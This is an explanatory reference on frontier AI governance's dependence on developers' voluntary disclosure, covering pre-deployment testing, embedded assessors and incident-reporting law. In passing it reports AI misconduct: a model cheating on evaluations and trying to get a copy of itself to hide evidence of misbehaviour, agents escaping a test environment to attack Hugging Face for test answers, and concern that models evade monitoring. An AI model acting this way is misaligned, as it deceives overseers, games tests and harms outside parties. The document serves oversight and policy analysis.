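# How far AI governance depends on frontier developers' voluntary cooperation and disclosure

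## What governments depend on frontier developers to tell them

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and working practices through which governments and other outsiders try to keep AI development safe and accountable. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025 from only eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Laws define the group more narrowly, by the computing power used to train a model and by the company's revenue.

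Few developers can afford to build frontier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the figure has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Independent researchers cannot afford to build a comparable model to check a company's claims about its own. A government that wants to know what a new model can do before its release therefore has to ask the company that built it, and most of what governments know about the most capable systems comes from the companies that built them. Anyone who drafts AI policy or relies on it has reason to care how much of this information companies share voluntarily, and what governments would still learn if several companies stopped sharing it at once.

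### Why the evidence sits inside the companies

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the safety information that a developer holds. The list covers current and planned training runs, including the model's architecture, computing power, data and training objectives. It also covers the results of internal and external safety tests, incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the company's safeguards, including cases in which they failed or nobody adopted them. Outsiders can observe very little of this for themselves, and a near miss, by definition, does no damage that they would notice.

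The gap is widest for models that a company has not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders learn so little about such systems. Once a model is on the market, information about it comes from users' complaints and from the researchers, journalists and competitors who examine it. None of these sources exist for a model that only employees use. An internal model may also be riskier than the released version. Companies often work internally with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal system change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. The risks grow as companies hand AI research over to these systems. OpenAI's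 chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies rely less on voluntary disclosure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Kolt and colleagues also point to aviation authorities, which can inspect new aircraft technologies in depth. AI regulators, by comparison, have often lagged behind developments in the technology. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models that most of today's AI products run on.

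Companies have some good reasons for withholding details of their training data, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping their models secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. How much they withhold is hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects once in use. Those scores are two years old. The scorers also worked from reports that the developers submitted, so even the measurement of openness depended on the companies.

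Expertise is also concentrated at frontier developers. Two of the ten people who wrote the inventory of safety information worked at Google DeepMind. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, has since moved to Anthropic. This doesn't discredit their work, but a government that wants independent advice on what developers should disclose is recruiting from the same pool of experts as the developers.

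### Four instruments, and three things a developer can give

Governments and the public have four main instruments for narrowing the gap.

- Testing access means that outsiders evaluate a model, preferably before its release (pre-deployment testing). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this under voluntary agreements, as does a body in the US Commerce Department known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
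- An incident report is an account of a case in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm, or came close to it.
- A model card or system card is a document in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards.
- Public commitments are pledges such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many companies have also published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards.

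Discussions of "transparency" tend to conflate access, disclosure and truthfulness. A developer gives access when it lets outsiders examine its models and logs or question its staff. It discloses when it publishes a statement about these things or gives one to outsiders. It is truthful when the statement matches what the company knows and omits nothing that would change a reader's mind. A developer can do any of these without the others. It can publish a long system card and let nobody outside test the model. It can let a government institute query one model for two weeks and never mention a more capable one that its engineers use every day. It can also do everything the outsiders ask and then write a misleading summary of the results.

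The tobacco industry is the classic example of companies making disclosures while hiding the truth. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty. US law required a warning on every packet from 1966. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, and the warning was one line long and did not disclose their internal findings. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They draw the narrower lesson that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that somebody independent has to check, because a company can distort what the public believes even when good evidence exists.

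### "Trust but verify", and what a legal duty leaves to goodwill

The California report made that lesson half of a formula, "trust but verify", which is the clearest official statement that policy on frontier AI begins from what companies disclose. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill. The report acknowledges that developers understand their technology better than anyone else does, but it calls for independent validation of their claims and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. It states that "Holistic transparency begins with requirements on industry to publish information about their systems", so whoever checks the claims afterwards starts from what the company has chosen to publish.

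California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say it lets companies design their own risk management, relies on them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Kwon and Casper are more critical of the California and New York statutes. Both call for summaries of the risks from internal use but leave the underlying test data with the company, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either for establishing whether a summary is accurate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also think California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, so much of the verification the law provides for still has to be built.

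A mandatory rule can still depend on a company's goodwill, because the company first decides whether the duty applies to it and later writes the account. The California and New York laws, for instance, call for a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, calls for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer judges which changes are material.

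Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a hypothetical company that assesses an internal system in January. Through February, its engineers fine-tune the system every day, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March, the system may be substantially more capable than the one they assessed. Without lying or breaking a rule, the company can class each change as immaterial, and it then has no duty to report until its next quarterly report, which will only be a summary.

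According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), California, New York and the EU all expect developers to report something to regulators about the models they use internally, but it remains unclear which facts those reports should include. A few laws and bills let officials demand more information, but this helps only when officials already know there is something to ask for.

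### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning is a method for dealing with this kind of dependence. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer rely on extrapolating from recent trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's current operations or plans. The method has five steps and is used to identify what must stay true for an existing plan to work.

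The planners first identify the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes in the plan. The 1993 text calls these "important"; Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls them "load-bearing", which is clearer. An assumption can concern something that matters a great deal without being load-bearing. For example, the Army's planners assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, but its operations would have stayed the same if it fought alone. They also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing, because the whole operational concept was in trouble if those weapons were not effective.

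The next step is to ask which assumptions are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the period that the plan covers. Nobody has to predict the event; it is enough that it could happen. For an assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners then define

- signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable the assumption is;
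- shaping actions, which are meant to influence whether the assumption holds;
- hedging actions, which prepare the organization for the case in which it fails anyway.

Hedging is the hardest, because planners have to treat a possible failure as certain and replan from there. Dewar uses the example of a dinner for two at a restaurant. The assumption that the other person will be available is load-bearing, and on a first date it is also vulnerable. If the plan depends on a patio table, a forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car is unreliable, taking it to the repair shop is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedge.

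A good signpost has to be unambiguous and difficult to fake. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could fall steeply if better relations with Moscow led Western Europe to drop an informal agreement that limited the Soviet share of its oil and gas markets to 35 percent. Shell's planners therefore listed people whose rise would mean that the Soviet Union was opening up, including Mikhail Gorbachev. A change of leader in Moscow was public, so nobody had to rely on a supplier to report it.

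Dewar and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the method works. They think the fair test is whether planners find it useful. Its main use here is to expose an assumption that has become too familiar to notice. Dewar warns that the assumptions behind a successful plan can become so routine in an organization that nobody thinks to challenge them.

AI governance appears to depend on frontier developers continuing to share information in good faith. A testing institute with no models to test would have to become a different kind of institution, and so would an incident office that received only what companies chose to send. Competition could plausibly weaken this cooperation, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. Some policy instruments depend on developers' good faith more than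 others.

Signposts, the signals that would show an outsider that cooperation was ending, are a particular problem because the developers produce most of them. Open refusal is easy to see, but in a quiet withdrawal reports arrive later, cover less or become less candid, which from outside looks much like a company with little to report. Dewar and colleagues also point out that a single event can undermine several assumptions together. Signs of a Soviet break-up in 1985 would have affected plans for nuclear deterrence, military bases and NATO. A price war or a change of leadership could likewise weaken a developer's testing agreement, system cards and pledges in the same few months. A joint withdrawal occurs when developers pull back from several instruments, or several developers pull back, in the same period and for the same cause.

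### Five questions to ask of any instrument

Asking the same five questions about each agreement or law helps show where it depends on goodwill. The questions were written for this reference and do not come from any statute or standard.

1. Who decides that the duty applies?
2. Who holds the evidence?
3. Who writes the account?
4. Who can check it?
5. What follows refusal?

Governments can get information from frontier developers in much the same ways that cities can get it from restaurants. Suppose one city sends inspectors, some owners in a second city choose to post a hygiene statement in the window, and a third city requires every restaurant with "extensive" food preparation to post one.

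| Question | City inspection | Voluntary statement | Compulsory statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the duty applies? | The city | There is no duty | The owner, who judges what "extensive" means |
| Who holds the evidence? | The owner, until the inspector walks in | The owner | The owner |
| Who writes the account? | The inspector | The owner | The owner |
| Who can check it? | The inspector, and a court on appeal | Nobody | Nobody, unless an employee talks |
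| What follows refusal? | A fine or closure | Nothing, or some lost custom | A fine for an empty window |

The third city legally requires owners to post a statement and fines those who don't, so nearly every window has a notice. But an owner with mice can avoid the fine by posting a favorable notice. The city has secured disclosure but not access, so it relies on the owner for the truth just as the second city does. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the summaries of internal risk that California and New York require have much the same form.

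The table doesn't imply that owners are dishonest. Most may keep spotless kitchens and describe them accurately. The questions show how much depends on the owner's honesty, and a planner needs to know that even when quite confident that the owner is honest.

The power to inspect developers is of little use if a government learns of a developer only when it chooses to register. New York's law requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state and renew it every two years, so officials there at least have a list of companies. Kwon and Casper found no such requirement in California's law, so the state must work out for itself which companies the law covers. Even New York's list doesn't show which models the companies run internally.

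## Testing access for government institutes and outside assessors

Outside testers are the closest thing frontier AI has to inspectors, but each test requires the developer's agreement. Some testers work for governments, mainly at UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, and others work for private research organizations. The developer also decides most of the details that determine how much they can find out.

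### What the developer controls in a pre-deployment test

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement and described both the results and the testing conditions (METR, 2026). UK AISI has what its director, Henry de Zoete, calls "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. A company can keep such an arrangement and still exclude a particular model from it, so the first sign of reduced access may be a release that no outsider reports having tested.

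Gaps in the record of outside evaluations are hard to interpret. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports and marks the ones it carried out in partnership with a developer. The list includes GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in between. Readers can't tell from the list whether OpenAI didn't offer access or METR's staff were too busy investigating a security incident at OpenAI that summer.

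Once an access agreement is in place, the developer chooses which version of the model outside assessors test. Companies save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. *Scheming research*, from Apollo Research, a lab that looks for deceptive behavior in models, records a "near-final checkpoint" for GPT-5.3-Codex. A near-final version may be adequate, but testers can't compare it with the finished product before release. If access were shrinking, reports like these would mention final checkpoints less often and early ones more often.

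The developer also decides whether the safeguards are on. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have carried it out, so they ask for a version that doesn't refuse. METR had one for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had them for a test published in December 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra tried to take over a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, both models succeeded in every run they completed. Testers with only the public versions might have recorded a series of refusals. It is therefore a warning sign if reports no longer include whether the safeguards were on.

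Testing time matters more as models improve, because better models can work on a problem for longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on that network took 42.6 hours, so testers with less than a week could watch one attempt, adjust the setup and perhaps try once more. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini, in 2025, than with the earlier o1. Outsiders learned this from METR, which also said at the time that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

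Outside assessors can need a developer's documents as much as access to its model. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors at software and research tasks, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

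The last stage is review before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". If a developer became less cooperative at this stage, outsiders would find it hardest to notice, because they would not learn of a blocked conclusion unless the tester was free to mention it. Testers have one sanction of their own, withholding a verdict. Apollo examined a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and declined to give any formal assessment.

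### The British and American institutes

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. They still consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Britain has no major developer of its own, so the frontier models the institute tests come from companies abroad.

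The American center, CAISI, can test models from more companies. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

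The center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, though its main role stayed much the same, according to FedScoop. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches a September 2026 executive order that, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one.

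The center is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its legal footing does not appear to have changed with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that makes "voluntary agreements" with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, and it cites no statute. A June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a testing center at NIST under yet another name. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can probably remake the center by announcement, as Lutnick did.

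A voluntary agreement depends on the people on both sides, and those in charge on the American side have also changed quickly. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Chris Fall resigned three months after he became director in April 2026, and that the department gave no reason. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report, based on unnamed officials, that three senior staff would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center.

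### The interruption of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, available only to approved partners. UK AISI had not tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

De Zoete acknowledged the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. In its announcement, Anthropic limited access to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The reason for the omission is less certain, because Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions, and the talk of a "wider protectionist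 shift" among American companies came from British officials whom the Financial Times did not name.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An unnamed senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House didn't reply to Politico or Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico,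 and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

It is also unclear how many models the request affected. Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* took these to be among the models affected, but The Indian Express noted in October that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is known to have missed.

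The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) ran a Reuters report that relied on the Telegraph and had no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives or either company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and nobody has published the date of the request itself. By the time of the second report, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

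UK AISI always had models to test. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, which came about a week before the launch of Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. In December the institute published results from tests with OpenAI's safeguards disabled, which show that it still had deep access to at least one developer's models, but not whether it had GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

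In this case the US government interrupted the testing, rather than price competition or a new chief executive. Neither company is reported to have lost interest in working with UK AISI, and both might have continued if the government had not intervened. The administration reportedly made a request, not an order, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously because the US had temporarily barred foreign users from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to get those restrictions lifted. Given that history, it is hard to describe Anthropic's actions in September as purely voluntary.

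According to the official, the policy delayed Britain's access until after the Americans' but did not deny it. For pre-deployment testing, a delay can have nearly the same effect as a denial. If the American review ends on launch day, the British institute gets the model at the same time as everyone else or, for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1, after a set of American companies. The reported request also reached two developers at once and for the same reason, so it could have led both to withdraw access, though only Anthropic is known to have held a model back.

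Narayan said he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models because of "the conversations we've had". He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Private assessors inside the companies

Private organizations' early access was less steady than the government institutes'. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) reported that METR, contrary to a common belief, had no continuing relationship with the large developers. In the first half of 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but it appeared to have had no special access in the year since, and other evaluators seemed to have had little.

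By 2026 METR had much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The companies also approved which of that information METR could disclose. But METR found that access to a model is not enough to answer some questions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it worried that future models might appear better behaved only because they had learned in training to evade the company's monitoring. METR thought an ordinary pre-deployment test could not rule this out, because checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

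Interest in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, grew quickly after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says they first had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

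In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* observed in October that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to. That autumn METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee had spent three weeks in the spring attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring to find its weaknesses.

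OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the program to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. The terms below come from press reports and from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

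| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; staff whom OpenAI selects; four months | Two reports; statements by staff only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo confirms them independently |
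| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected tests and safety documents; six weeks | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

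Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms unusually openly. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI vets, can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report. The public will learn nothing specific about the internal-only model, even though outsiders already know least about models of this kind.

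Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR needs developers' money less than it once did, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But assessors still depend on developers for access, without which they can't carry out an assessment, and OpenAI decides who gets a second pilot.

OpenAI could also end these arrangements without cancelling anything. The Transluce pilot ends after six weeks. According to Transluce's announcement, which has no termination clause, both sides intend to do a follow-up in early 2027 but have not finalized the details. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope. OpenAI could let the first phase finish and offer narrower terms for the next.

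Critics think the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

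Some employees may hesitate to talk anyway. In the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whichever account is right, the firings give colleagues a reason to hesitate before telling an assessor about a problem. If they hold back, assessors will have less access even if the written terms stay the same.

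### The five questions

| Question | Government institutes | Private assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the duty applies? | There is no duty; the developer chooses which models to submit | There is no duty; the developer agrees to the scope of each assessment |
| Who holds the evidence? | The developer, apart from the institute's own test results | The developer, on whose premises and equipment the embedded assessors work |
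| Who writes the account? | The institute | The assessor, subject to the developer's redactions |
| Who can check it? | Other testers whom the developer admits; more people once the model is on sale | For Transluce, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees the full version |
| What follows refusal? | No penalty in Britain; none under the American agreements, though Washington has other means of pressure | No penalty, but some assessors may publish the refusal |

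Outside testing does better than a company's own statement on the third question because someone else writes the account. A developer that wanted to hide a dangerous capability would have to deceive skilled people with access to the model. But the answers to the first and last questions are as weak as they are for a company's voluntary statement.

### Whether mutual benefit keeps access going

Developers benefit from outside tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that they protect against blind spots and build trust. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities, work a sensible company would pay for. Classified testing probably gives developers the benefit of government knowledge about weapons and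 cyberattacks that they couldn't buy. The growth in access since 2024 also suggests that developers benefit. While they competed fiercely with each other, METR went from no special access to reviewing internal risk reports, and CAISI went from two agreements to five.

This is a good reason to expect some testing to continue, but a weaker reason to expect that testers will get to choose what they test. A developer benefits most from outsiders who find flaws it can fix before a launch, and least from those who check whether it keeps its own safety promises. None of the four November assessments checks whether such promises are kept, as thezvi points out. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the survey of misbehavior METR had proposed, while Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. One round of pilots doesn't establish a pattern,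 but it fits the theory that companies commission the scrutiny they find useful.

Developers can also have genuine security reasons to cut access. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, had misconfigured a test environment so that models could reach the public internet. Earlier that year, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If a company responded to such incidents by allowing shorter visits and providing fewer unprotected models, outsiders could not tell from the new terms whether it was being prudent or using security as a pretext.

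Mutual benefit also failed to protect UK AISI's access in September, because the US government had a say and did not share in the benefit. Access apparently returned within weeks, which supports the optimists' view, but this followed talks between governments. Britain had no enforceable right to the models, and the companies' own interest had not been strong enough to maintain access. Pre-deployment tests must happen before release, so later access can't make up for a missed one. Any plan that needs UK AISI to see every major model before release therefore depends on access that has already failed once.

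The follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027 will be a useful indicator of private assessors' access. It should last about eight weeks, cover more models, and examine how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. If OpenAI postpones or shortens it, outsiders have a fair chance of finding out, because Transluce has promised to publish refused requests.

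## Incident reports

Incident reports show outsiders what a model has already done, while pre-deployment tests show what it might do. In principle, developers have less control over incident reports than over tests, because outsiders can witness an accident, as they did several times in 2026. In most of those cases, however, the public learned whose model was responsible only because the developer disclosed it.

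### From an event to a report

A government can act on an incident only after several other things have happened.

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| The incident occurs | Nobody chooses this |
| Someone detects it | The developer, or a victim if the damage reaches one |
| Someone links it to a model | Usually only the developer, if the model is unreleased |
| Someone judges whether the law requires a report | The developer |
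| Someone files the report | The developer; in California, members of the public may also file |
| The authority acts | The authority, on the facts it has |

Outsiders may notice an incident that has a victim, though they may never learn which model was involved. If an agent disables monitoring inside the developer's own network, every step in reporting the incident except the last depends on the developer, unless an employee tells someone outside the company.

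### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
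- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

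The developer has 15 days to report an incident. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both periods start only when the developer discovers the incident or the risk, so neither deadline applies to incidents a company misses because it didn't look for them.

The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Californians can't obtain it through a public records request. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law counts a frontier developer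 as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so even for the smallest of these companies, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can use the same confidential portal. But the law requires the office to review developers' reports, not the public's. The form also includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which an outsider will rarely be able to answer.

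The EU's duty is broader. The AI Act places it on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

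- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other serious harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must therefore report more than California requires, and sooner, but regulators still depend on the developer to link the incident to its model.

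American officials might eventually benefit from the European reports, for example if California learned from the Commission about an incident at a San Francisco company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### The Hugging Face attack as a reporting case

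The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the California law a little over six months after it took effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

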